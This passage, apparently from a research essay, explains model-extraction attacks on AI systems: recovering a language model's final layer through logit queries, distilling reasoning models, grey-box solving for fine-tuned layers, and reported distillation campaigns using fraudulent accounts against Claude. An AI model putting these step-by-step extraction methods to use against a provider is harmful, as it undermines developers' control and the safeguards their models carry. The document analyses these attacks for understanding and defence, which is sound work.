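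Real language models do not satisfy the theorem's assumption. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, point out that different prefixes lead to almost entirely different continuations. A paragraph that plausibly follows one Wikipedia extract has practically no chance of following another. The rows for different prefixes therefore share almost no non-zero cells, and no row is a combination of the others.

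### Logits and the width of the final layer

The situation is different if the table contains logits instead of probabilities. Logits are the scores a language model computes for each possible next token. The model converts them to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities determine the logits up to an additive constant, which Golowich and colleagues fix by setting the average logit to zero.

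A model's logits can have a much lower rank than its probabilities. One example is a model that writes 20 random bits and then repeats them. Each of the 2^20 possible strings has its own continuation, so the table of probabilities has a rank of about a million. But a state of 21 numbers, one for each bit and one constant, is enough to generate the text. At each step of the repetition, the logits are a linear function of the stored bit, so a logit rank of at most 21 is enough to reproduce the model as closely as desired.

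For a single next token, low logit rank follows from the architecture of most language models. The model summarises the prompt as a hidden vector of h numbers, where h is the width of the model, and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row per token:

logits = W × hidden vector

Every output vector is therefore a combination of the h columns of W. If h is 4,096 and there are 100,000 tokens, the outputs lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space. An attacker who collects more than h output vectors can find h by counting how many are linearly independent. The space they span also reveals W, but only up to a linear change of coordinates, because replacing W with WA for any invertible matrix A and multiplying the hidden vector by A⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged.

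In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this low-rank structure to attack commercial models. They recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, released the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to block the attack, which needs complete output vectors or some way to reconstruct them.

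Attackers can remove part of the ambiguity in W. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the model normalises its hidden vectors just before the final layer, which places them on a sphere. The output vectors then lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting its shape leaves only a rotation or reflection of the coordinates unknown. According to the same paper, if a narrow nonlinear layer sits one layer further back, the hidden vectors can form a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space it spans, so measuring the surface reveals the bottleneck.

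The final layer is a small part of a large model. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its final layer has around 620 million weights, or 0.35 percent of the total. The final layer also can't generate text without the rest of the model, which computes the hidden vector.

### Measuring rank over longer continuations

Low rank for one token doesn't imply low rank for longer texts. Suppose the logits after prefix h and continuation f are a number c(h, f) times a fixed vector. The next-token table then has rank 1, but the numbers c(h, f) can form any table, including one filled by a pseudorandom function.

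In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) therefore measured longer texts directly. Their *extended logit matrix* has a row for each prefix and a column for each pair of continuation and possible next token. Each cell contains the logit of that token after the prefix and continuation. They calculated pieces of this matrix for five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, the last of which is not a transformer. The largest pieces had about 10,000 prefixes and 10,000 continuations, usually with the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

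Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 matrices whose sizes are its singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. In the trained models, the i-th singular value fell roughly as i^−α, with α usually just above 1/2 (0.536 for OLMo-7b). When α is above 1/2, some fixed rank achieves any given relative error however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 1/2, high accuracy requires a rank proportional to the size of the matrix. Before training, OLMo-1b had an α of only 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

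Golowich and colleagues then used this low-rank structure to generate text. They wrote a prompt as a weighted combination of 40,000 nonsense prompts made by shuffling tokens. To choose each new token, they queried OLMo-1b on the nonsense prompts, each followed by the text generated so far, and combined the logits with the same weights. Over 15 tokens, the resulting distribution was closer to OLMo-1b's real output distribution than an earlier checkpoint's was. After a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, the continuations were usually about a radio station, though some were garbled.

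This is strong evidence that the linear relationships are real, but it isn't yet a way to copy a model. Each token took 40,000 queries to the original model. Finding the weights also required querying the original on the target prompt followed by thousands of different continuations. The relationships overlapped substantially between all pairs of trained models, so Golowich and colleagues expect that an attacker could find the weights with a different model, but they did not test this.

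### Learning a model from its logits

The same paper proves that a learner with logit queries can efficiently learn any model whose extended matrix has exact rank d. A logit query returns the logits of every possible next token after a prefix the learner chooses. Samples alone would not be enough, because a noisy parity has logit rank 2 and is believed to be hard to learn from samples.

No real model has an exact low rank, so in December 2025 Golowich and colleagues extended the theorem to models that are only approximately low rank. Their learner starts with a few continuations, predicts logits from them, and checks the predictions against the target on sampled texts. Whenever a prediction fails, it adds the continuation that exposed the failure. In a space of d dimensions, only about d such failures can occur at each position, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the process ends. The learner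 can't choose its columns by sampling, as Liu and Moitra's does, because continuations too rare to appear in any sample can still affect the combinations of logits it needs.

The learner also needs a new method to keep errors from growing, because the KL projection is no longer a convex problem when the learner combines logits. It instead solves a linear program that finds the weights for all positions at once and limits their size.

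If a model is only approximately low rank, the approximation may fail on strange texts, and a learner that chooses its inputs might query those texts. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by building each query from pieces of two texts sampled from the target model, plus freely chosen tokens at the end of each piece. The model therefore has to be close to low rank only on average over such texts.

They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that generates children's stories. Their copy had rank 4,000 and generated readable phrases such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". This shows that the approach can produce language, but readable sentences are weak evidence that the copy closely matches the original model, especially for stories this simple.

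### From approximate rank to a practical copy

The theorem requires a much better approximation than real models provide. The error at rank d must be at most 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. When Golowich and colleagues measured the average error for OLMo2-1b at ranks from 5 to 500, it fell as about 1/d^0.1, so a hundredfold increase in rank reduced the error by only about 37 percent. Even if C were 1, the theorem would require a 99 percent reduction over the same range.

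It's also uncertain whether the pattern extends to the full matrix. In the October paper, the fitted α tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, and 0.536 is only slightly above the threshold of 1/2. If α stays at 0.536, a fixed rank is enough in theory, but halving the relative error in the full matrix would take roughly 200 million times the rank.

The polynomials are enormous as well. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of queries is

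T^13 × d^4 × (number of tokens in the vocabulary) / ε^4

where ε is the permitted total variation distance. For texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an ε of 0.1, this is 10^47 queries. The same settings require the logits to match a low-rank matrix to within about 3 × 10^−12, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The 16-bit arithmetic common in large models is far too coarse for this. These are the requirements of a proof, and a practical algorithm might need far less, as the trial on TinyStories-8M suggests. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a cheap attack on a commercial model.

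The owner can also block logit queries by returning only text, and sampling is a poor substitute. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in a billion samples, yet its logit counts as much towards the average as that of a common word. Liu and Moitra's learner would work with text alone, but it requires low probability rank, which real models lack.

None of these obstacles proves that language models are hard to copy. The theorems show that a model with low enough rank is learnable, so an owner cannot infer that their model is safe from copying just because some language models compute pseudorandom functions. But approximate low rank holds only on average over typical text, so a model could be close to low rank and still compute a hard-to-learn function on prompts that almost never occur.

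## Copying behaviour without recovering the weights

A thief needs only a copy that works on the inputs customers send, not the target model's weights or its answers to arbitrary inputs. Thieves usually make such a copy by training a new network on the target's answers. Hardness theorems rule out copies with low error under particular input distributions, which can be very different from the inputs customers send.

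### Noise and photographs

Chen and colleagues measure a copy's error on Gaussian inputs, which look like television static when displayed as images. In Daniely and Vardi's theorem on random weights, an adversary picks the inputs after seeing the weights. A model's customers don't send Gaussian noise or pick their inputs based on the weights.

Suppose customers send handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and each digit fits in a central box of 20 by 20. The other 384 pixels are always black. A standard Gaussian number has at most an 8 percent chance of being within 0.1 of any given value, so the probability that all 384 border pixels of a Gaussian image are that close to black is below 10^−420. A copy could therefore misread every digit and still have almost no error on Gaussian images. The theorem rules out only copies that do well on Gaussian images, so it doesn't rule out a copy that reads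 every digit correctly but could be useless on those images.

### The argument from training

Jagielski and Papernot give a simple reason to expect that copying will work in Jagielski and Papernot (2020), *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*. The owner got the model by running a learning algorithm, so an attacker should be able to get a reasonable model by learning too. In full, the argument assumes that:

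1. An efficient procedure produced the target from a finite amount of data.
2. The attacker can get similar inputs.
3. The target's answers can serve as labels for those inputs.

If so, the attacker can train a model with comparable performance at comparable cost.

Copying a trained model's behaviour is compatible with the hardness theorems, because training on data alone could not have produced the networks in their proofs. If ordinary training produced a model, that is evidence that the task is feasible to learn.

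The argument is not a proof, because the owner's procedure worked on the owner's labels and might work less well on the target's answers, which include mistakes. If the target is right on 95 percent of inputs and the copy agrees with it on 97 percent, the copy is right on at least 92 percent. But only an experiment can show whether training achieves that level of agreement.

The argument also establishes only the copy's accuracy, not its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the target. Two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time may agree on as few as 80 percent of inputs. A copy that corrects some of the target's mistakes is more accurate but less faithful. This suits a thief, but makes the copy less useful for rehearsing attacks, because an input that fools the copy also has to fool the target. Neither attacker needs an exactly equivalent copy, so the NP-hardness of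 verifying equivalence doesn't hinder them.

### Copies of image classifiers

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues tested this kind of attack on two sets of small colour images, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They gave the attacker the owner's training images without the labels and let it query the target on a few of them. One version of the attack trained a copy on only the queried images. The other used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that also predicts labels for the remaining images and trains on them.

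| Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Queried images only, 250 queries | 79.3% | 53.4% |
| MixMatch, 250 queries | 95.8% | 88.0% |
| Queried images only, 4,000 queries | 94.3% | 86.5% |
| MixMatch, 4,000 queries | 97.1% | 93.3% |

The owner had used about 73,000 labels for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. With MixMatch, 250 queries gave a better copy than 4,000 queries without it.

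The attacker must have made these copies without recovering the target's weights. With ten classes, 250 answers contain at most 2,500 scores, while a network of this type has about 1.5 million weights. The attacker needed to find only one of the many settings of the weights that let a network read house numbers well.

However, this attacker had the owner's images, so the assumption about similar inputs was guaranteed to hold. The same paper describes a more realistic attack on a 193-million-parameter classifier trained on a billion private Instagram images. The attacker could not see those images and instead used public ones from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

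The target's top five predictions included the correct class for 97.2 percent of test images. The best copy reached 94.3 percent, so it made about twice as many errors. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet's own public labels, with no queries, reached 93.7 percent. Querying the target therefore improved the result by only 0.6 percentage points. Most of the copy's performance came from the public images, and it acquired very little of what the target had learned from its billion private ones.

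### Why two runs of the same training disagree

Jagielski and colleagues also measured how much of a copy's behaviour is due to chance. They used a target model to label clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, then repeatedly trained copies on those labels. In some runs, the copies started with the target's initial weights and saw the training images in the same order, so only tiny differences in GPU arithmetic remained. In other runs, both the initial weights and the order were different.

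| Agreement on | Same initial weights and order | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Images altered to fool the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

When two copies trained on the same answers disagree about an image, those answers did not determine how the copies would classify it. An attacker who knows the owner's data, architecture and training method still cannot reproduce the randomness in the owner's training run. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the exact training set could not get above about 93.4 percent fidelity by training.

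That number applies to this dataset and training method. The MixMatch copies of the SVHN classifier reached 97.6 percent fidelity, and an attacker could probably increase fidelity by querying more images on which the copies disagree. Recovering the weights directly, where possible, avoids the limit.

The limit also does not prevent theft. The classifiers here were right on about 90 percent of the test images, so 93.4 percent agreement means that the copies repeated at least a third of the target's mistakes. The results are more reassuring for reconnaissance, because agreement was much lower on altered images, which are the ones this attacker cares about. The same networks agreed on most real images despite their low agreement on noise, so error on noise can be a poor guide to a copy's usefulness.

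### Private data and computing power

A model's owner can dispute each assumption in the argument from training. For example, the attacker may not have inputs similar to those the model normally receives. Someone who wants to copy a classifier for rare diseases needs medical scans to send it, and a hospital may hold the only large collection. The attacker could query the model on other images, but would learn less about how it handles scans. This objection is good for specialised models but much weaker for general language models, since anyone can write prompts or collect them from users.

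Even with plenty of inputs, the answers may not contain everything the target learned from private data. For example, an attacker who sends a photograph to the classifier trained on Instagram images gets its prediction for that photograph, but not the many private images that shaped the prediction.

An efficient training procedure can still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so some attackers can't afford to copy a model even at "comparable cost". Querying the model replaces the need for labels, but the attacker must still pay for the computation.

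This matters especially for language models, which developers first pretrain on huge amounts of text and then refine in post-training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against copying mainly affect post-training, while limits on remote access to computing power have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. The same article cites a person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, who said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. If Chan is right, querying a competitor's model supplements pretraining but does not replace it.

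### Reinforcement learning

Developers now do much of their post-training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. The tasks and graders together are called environments. They can be expensive to build, and owners keep them private.

But an attacker may not need the environments, because the target's answers already contain the solutions that reinforcement learning found. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a direct comparison in its paper on the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written-out solutions generated with R1. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model.

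The student solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8 percent. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the small model, the model solved only 47 percent. The student trailed R1 by more on graduate-level science questions, scoring 62.1 percent to R1's 71.5 percent.

This is strong evidence that private environments alone offer little protection if the interface reveals full solutions. However, the student was already a capable pretrained model. DeepSeek also owned the teacher, so it could collect the teacher's complete reasoning, while a commercial interface may show only a summary.

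The target model can also help an attacker build reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its own environments.

Long tasks may be harder to copy than single answers. Suppose the teacher gets each step of a task right 99.9 percent of the time and the student 99 percent, and that one mistake ruins the result. The two are almost indistinguishable on a single step, but over 100 steps the teacher succeeds about 90 percent of the time and the student about 37 percent. The gap may be smaller in practice because real models can notice and correct mistakes. Still, a high score on short questions does not show that a student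 can match its teacher on work that takes hours.

### Memorised private records

Some of what a model has learned may follow no pattern. Suppose an owner trains a model on a million records, each pairing a customer number with a random bit, and the model memorises them all. An attacker cannot learn anything about one customer by asking about another. An attacker who asks about 250,000 customers knows those bits and has to guess the other 750,000. The copy is right about a random customer 62.5 percent of the time, and no amount of computing power can improve this.

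With random records, the attacker lacks information, because the answers they already have don't contain the missing bits. This differs from the computational barrier of a pseudorandom function, where the attacker soon has enough answers to determine the key but no feasible way to find it.

The attacker has to ask for each record separately or get the model to list many in one answer. This is slow, but the effort grows only in proportion to the number of records. If the owner needed a million records to train the model, a million short queries would copy them all, unless the owner limits queries.

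The attacker's task becomes far harder if the prompts are also secret. If the model outputs a record only after a random 128-bit code, the attacker must guess the code. But then ordinary customers never see these records, so the attacker can leave them out of the copy and lose nothing. Memorised records protect an owner best when customers regularly ask for them and each can ask only for their own.

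### How close distilled language models come

DeepSeek's comparison is unusually clean because the company controlled both models and reported scores for each. Claims about copies of other companies' models are harder to assess. In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found that distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it describes had collected. The report gives no scores, so the gap between student and teacher is unknown. It also says the safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the student, which would make the student a less faithful copy but would not bother a thief.

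According to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times), distillation cannot reproduce all the capabilities of a leading model or remove the need for advanced computing power, but it can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run. This is consistent with DeepSeek's results, in which the student came closer to its teacher in mathematics than in science.

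Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, shows how difficult it is to work out what a model gained from distillation. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 on several benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

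This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. But such text also circulates on the public web, and a model can learn to use another model's name without gaining its abilities. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, head of Moonshot's enterprise business, credited new architecture designs. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Ball's concession is somewhat more credible because he works for a competitor.

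### The campaigns that laboratories describe

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September it reported further campaigns, with these figures for five companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges claimed | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
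|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | reasoning, later also cyber capabilities |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | improved coding sessions, graded answers |

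Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The periods overlap, so the two totals for Alibaba cannot simply be added.

Anthropic says that some of these companies used their own customers' requests as inputs. By its account, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of a similar practice and says that Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions through Claude. A company that does this trains its copy on the kind of input its customers send, which is the kind the copy needs to handle well.

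The large numbers of exchanges don't directly measure how much capability was copied. Anthropic counts the exchanges it attributes to each company, whether or not they became training examples. For instance, it says that over ten days Zhipu used most of about three million exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba distilled Claude's capabilities into three generations of its Qwen models, but it doesn't measure how much this improved them.

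Outsiders also cannot check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners, but it has not published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on their access to chips. The accusations may still be true, and a company that runs a service is well placed to detect large coordinated campaigns. But outsiders would need access to the records to confirm the scale, and controlled training experiments to establish the benefit.

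OpenAI has made similar accusations. In written testimony to a US House committee, Yusuf Mahmood described a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. According to VOA, OpenAI also says it stopped an effort to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and traced part of it to people with ties to Moonshot.

In September, three US security agencies published an advisory that named six Chinese companies. The agencies claim, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, that distillation is the "core" of how these companies build models and that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it acquired through distillation. If so, that figure understates the cost of building such a model.

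None of the six accused companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba did not immediately respond either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

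China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations have no factual basis, and pointed out that Chinese models have appeared very soon after the leading American ones and are ahead in some capabilities. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the ministry also called distillation a widespread practice in both countries. It is widespread, but that does not settle whether these companies distilled Claude without permission. The timing doesn't settle it either, since Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

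The American accusations do not fully match one another. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). But in its September report, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mostly at the older Opus models. It describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which it says gave up because of Fable's safeguards.

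## What a public pretrained relative gives the attacker

The hardness theorems assume that the attacker knows nothing about the target's weights, but this is often false. Many companies fine-tune a public pretrained model, known as the base, on their own data, and an attacker can download the same base. These companies lose the protection of secret random starting weights, because fine-tuning starts from the base's public weights.

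### Extraction given the base

Write the target's weights as θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ is the public base and Δ is the change that fine-tuning made. This is extraction with side information, and the owner needs hardness to hold given the base:

> Every efficient attacker who knows θ₀ fails, with high probability, to copy the network with weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ comes from the owner's fine-tuning process.

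A theorem about networks with random weights doesn't imply this, because Δ is the only part the attacker doesn't know.

Δ can have far fewer parameters than the model. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method, freezes these weights and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a rank-8 update, the matrices are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the layer. If the target is a classifier with three classes, each answer contains two independent numbers, since the three probabilities add to 1. Counting equations against unknowns, the attacker needs about 33,000 answers to determine the update, compared with 8.4 million for the whole layer.

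But the number of unknowns doesn't determine how hard they are to find. At 16 bits each, 65,536 numbers are about a million bits. A 128-bit key is 8,192 times shorter, yet no one can feasibly find it. Suppose a public base model computes a cipher with the key set to zero, and the owner secretly changes 128 constants to set a different key. The attacker knows every other number in the network but can't predict its output, because a good cipher remains secure when everything except the key is public. A small difference therefore helps the attacker only if it has structure that the answers reveal.

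### What makes fine-tuning easier to recover than a key

Changing one bit of a cipher's key changes about half of its output bits, so a key that is almost right is no better than a random guess. A fine-tuned network usually responds much more smoothly to changes in its weights. If Δ is small enough, then

f(θ₀ + Δ, x) − f(θ₀, x) ≈ J(x)Δ

where J(x) contains the rates at which the base's output at x changes with each weight. The attacker can calculate J(x) from the base, and can find the left-hand side by sending x to both models. Each answer is then roughly a linear equation in Δ, and an approximate solution gives an approximate copy.

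Fine-tuning can also change the weights too much for this approximation to work. *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (Dayi and Chen, 2024) studies such changes in a network with one hidden layer. The attacker knows the base model's weight vectors w₁, …, w_k and output weights λ₁, …, λ_k. Fine-tuning has moved every weight vector along the same unknown direction u, from w_i to w_i + c_i u.

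For ReLU neurons and Gaussian inputs, there is a simple way to find u. The average of x × ReLU(w·x) is w/2. If the attacker multiplies the difference between the two models' outputs by x and averages the result, the known weight vectors cancel, which leaves

½ (λ₁c₁ + … + λ_k c_k) u

For three neurons with output weights of 1 and c values of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, this equals 0.25u. The method fails only if the sum in brackets is zero.

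Dayi and Chen prove that ordinary gradient training from the base also finds u, in a number of steps that grows linearly with the input dimension d and polynomially with the number of neurons. Each step uses one new example, which an attacker can get with one query. Their main results assume that u is perpendicular to all the base's weight vectors and that the c's have equal sizes and random signs, and they leave the worst case open.

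They also construct a case in which learning from scratch is much harder. Without the base, a correlational statistical-query learner needs about d^(p/2) queries, unless the answers are very precise. Here p is the degree of the polynomial each neuron computes, which can be any whole number above 2. For d = 1,000 and p = 6, that is about a billion queries. The number of steps from the base still grows only linearly with d. Like the similar bounds for deep random networks, this one doesn't cover attackers who choose their inputs.

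An update made with LoRA has low rank by design, but an owner who retrains all the weights may produce a high-rank update. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) presents a proof that gradient descent keeps weight updates in a low-dimensional subspace, but only for simplified networks without ReLUs or other nonlinear functions. Better evidence is that even rank-1 updates work well in practice, as Dayi and Chen note. An attacker may therefore be able to make a useful copy with a low-rank update even if the owner's update had high rank.

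### Nonsense queries and a pretrained start

The classic experiment on copying fine-tuned language models used BERT, which Google published in 2018. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT for several tasks, then tried to copy the resulting models without access to the training data. One task was SQuAD, in which the model picks out the words in a paragraph that answer a question.

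The attacker sent either real Wikipedia paragraphs or random strings of words. To make a question, it picked random words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. It then trained its own model on the target's answers. The copies reached the scores below with 87,599 queries, at an estimated cost of $115. The F1 score measures, out of 100, how well the chosen words overlap with the correct answer. The first column shows each network's score when trained on the real SQuAD data.

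| Attacker's network | Real data | Wikipedia queries | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, pretrained | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| QANet, no pretrained language model | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.9 |

Replacing the real data with nonsensical Wikipedia queries lowered the pretrained network's score by 4.5 points and QANet's by 20.7. QANet is a different and much smaller network, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, QANet learned the task reasonably well from real questions, so its size alone doesn't explain why it did so badly when trained on nonsense. Even with a tenth of the queries, the pretrained copy scored 72.4, well above QANet with all of them.

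The attacker didn't need to start from the same pretrained model as the target. When the target was the smaller BERT-base, an attacker using BERT-large scored 84.2, while one using BERT-base scored 83.0. Against BERT-large, an attacker using XLNet, a stronger model from another family, scored 89.2. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) also found that BERT-based services remained vulnerable when the attacker's architecture differed from the target's. A good general knowledge of language helped in these experiments, and the attacker could get that from any strong public model.

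The copies agreed with the target much less on strange inputs. On nonsense questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the copy trained on such questions agreed with the target at only 59.2 F1. This isn't much higher than the 53.0 that Krishna and colleagues measured between models fine-tuned from the same base on the same data that differed only in random seed. So the attacker had copied the skill without recovering Δ.

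### Solving for the last layer

If the attacker knows the target's exact base model, they may be able to calculate some of the target's weights directly. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier with two parts. A public encoder turns a text into a vector y, and a private last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of y's entries plus a constant.

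Suppose y has two entries and the score is a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + b. The attacker runs three texts through the public encoder and sends the same texts to the target:

| Vector from the public encoder | Target's score | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | a₁ + 2a₂ + b = 0.5 |
| (3, 1) | 5.5 | 3a₁ + a₂ + b = 5.5 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | a₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives a₁ = 2. Subtracting the third from the first gives a₁ + a₂ = 1, so a₂ = −1 and b = 0.5. BERT-base produces vectors with 768 entries, so 769 texts are enough unless their vectors are degenerate. The texts can be ordinary customer requests.

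If the interface returns probabilities instead of scores, the attacker solves for the differences between the scores, which the probabilities determine.

The public encoder gives the attacker the hidden vectors, so this attack leaves no change of coordinates undetermined, unlike the attack on the final layer of OpenAI's models. It also works for smooth networks.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested it on sentiment classification (SST-2) and on a task called MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are the results for BERT-base:

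| Task | Encoder | Target's accuracy | Copy's agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | left unchanged | 75% | 100% |
| SST-2 | fine-tuned | 91% | 83% |
| MNLI | left unchanged | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI | fine-tuned | 83% | 44% |

The attack copied models perfectly when the owner had trained only the last layer, but those models had little value because their accuracy was not far above chance, which is 33 percent on MNLI. When the owner also fine-tuned the encoder, the public encoder no longer produced the vectors that the target's last layer received, so the attacker was solving the wrong equations. The copy agreed with the target less often as the encoder's learning rate rose.

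A hybrid attack partly fixes this. The attacker first fine-tunes the public encoder on the target's answers, then uses the fine-tuned encoder to solve for the last layer. With enough queries, this improved accuracy over training alone in 17 of 18 tests, but by at most 3 percentage points, so exact algebra helped little when the encoder was only approximately right. For a small BERT model on MNLI, 39,270 queries gave a copy with 62.3 percent accuracy, compared with 60.7 percent from training alone and 77.7 percent for the target.

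### The same base or another one

LoRA has since made small updates to public models very common. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers that they had fine-tuned with rank-4 updates. Their attacker knew the class names, generated suitable images with a public image model, and made 10,000 queries. It trained its own rank-4 update on either the target's base model or a different one.

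| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Copy, same base | Copy, other base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| General objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

The same base gave much better copies, but the difference overstates the value of a match. The other base had the same architecture but came from a smaller image collection and a different training method, so it may simply have been a worse starting point for these tasks. The paper's abstract also claims a success rate of up to 96.6 percent "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with a different base. According to the paper's own results, this figure is for the same base, and the best result with the other base is 76.1 percent. (The success rate is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's.)

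Wang and colleagues copied the behaviour of these classifiers but did not recover the owner's update to the weights. A limited search found no attack that uses queries to recover the fine-tuned weights of a large language model, even when the attacker has the exact base model.

Research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, provides better evidence that a shared base matters. A student model trained on a teacher's answers can acquire a trait of the teacher even when the answers are unrelated to that trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment in which the trait was a skill. The teacher was a version of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fine-tuned to count letters. It answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and a student on the same base learned from those answers.

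The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student, trained on the original model's answers, did not improve. When training adapted only the attention layers of both the teacher and the student, the student gained 32.5 points and reached 59.8 percent. The original teacher scored 97.6 percent. A student built on a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent after learning from the teacher and 9.3 percent in the control.

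The linear approximation suggests why this happens. Training the student to match the teacher's output at x moves its weights by a positive multiple of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, at least in the first step. The component of this movement along Δ is proportional to the squared length of J(x)Δ, which is never negative, so to a first approximation no prompt, whatever its topic, can move the student's weights away from the teacher's. If the student starts from a different base, J(x) is different and this guarantee no longer holds.

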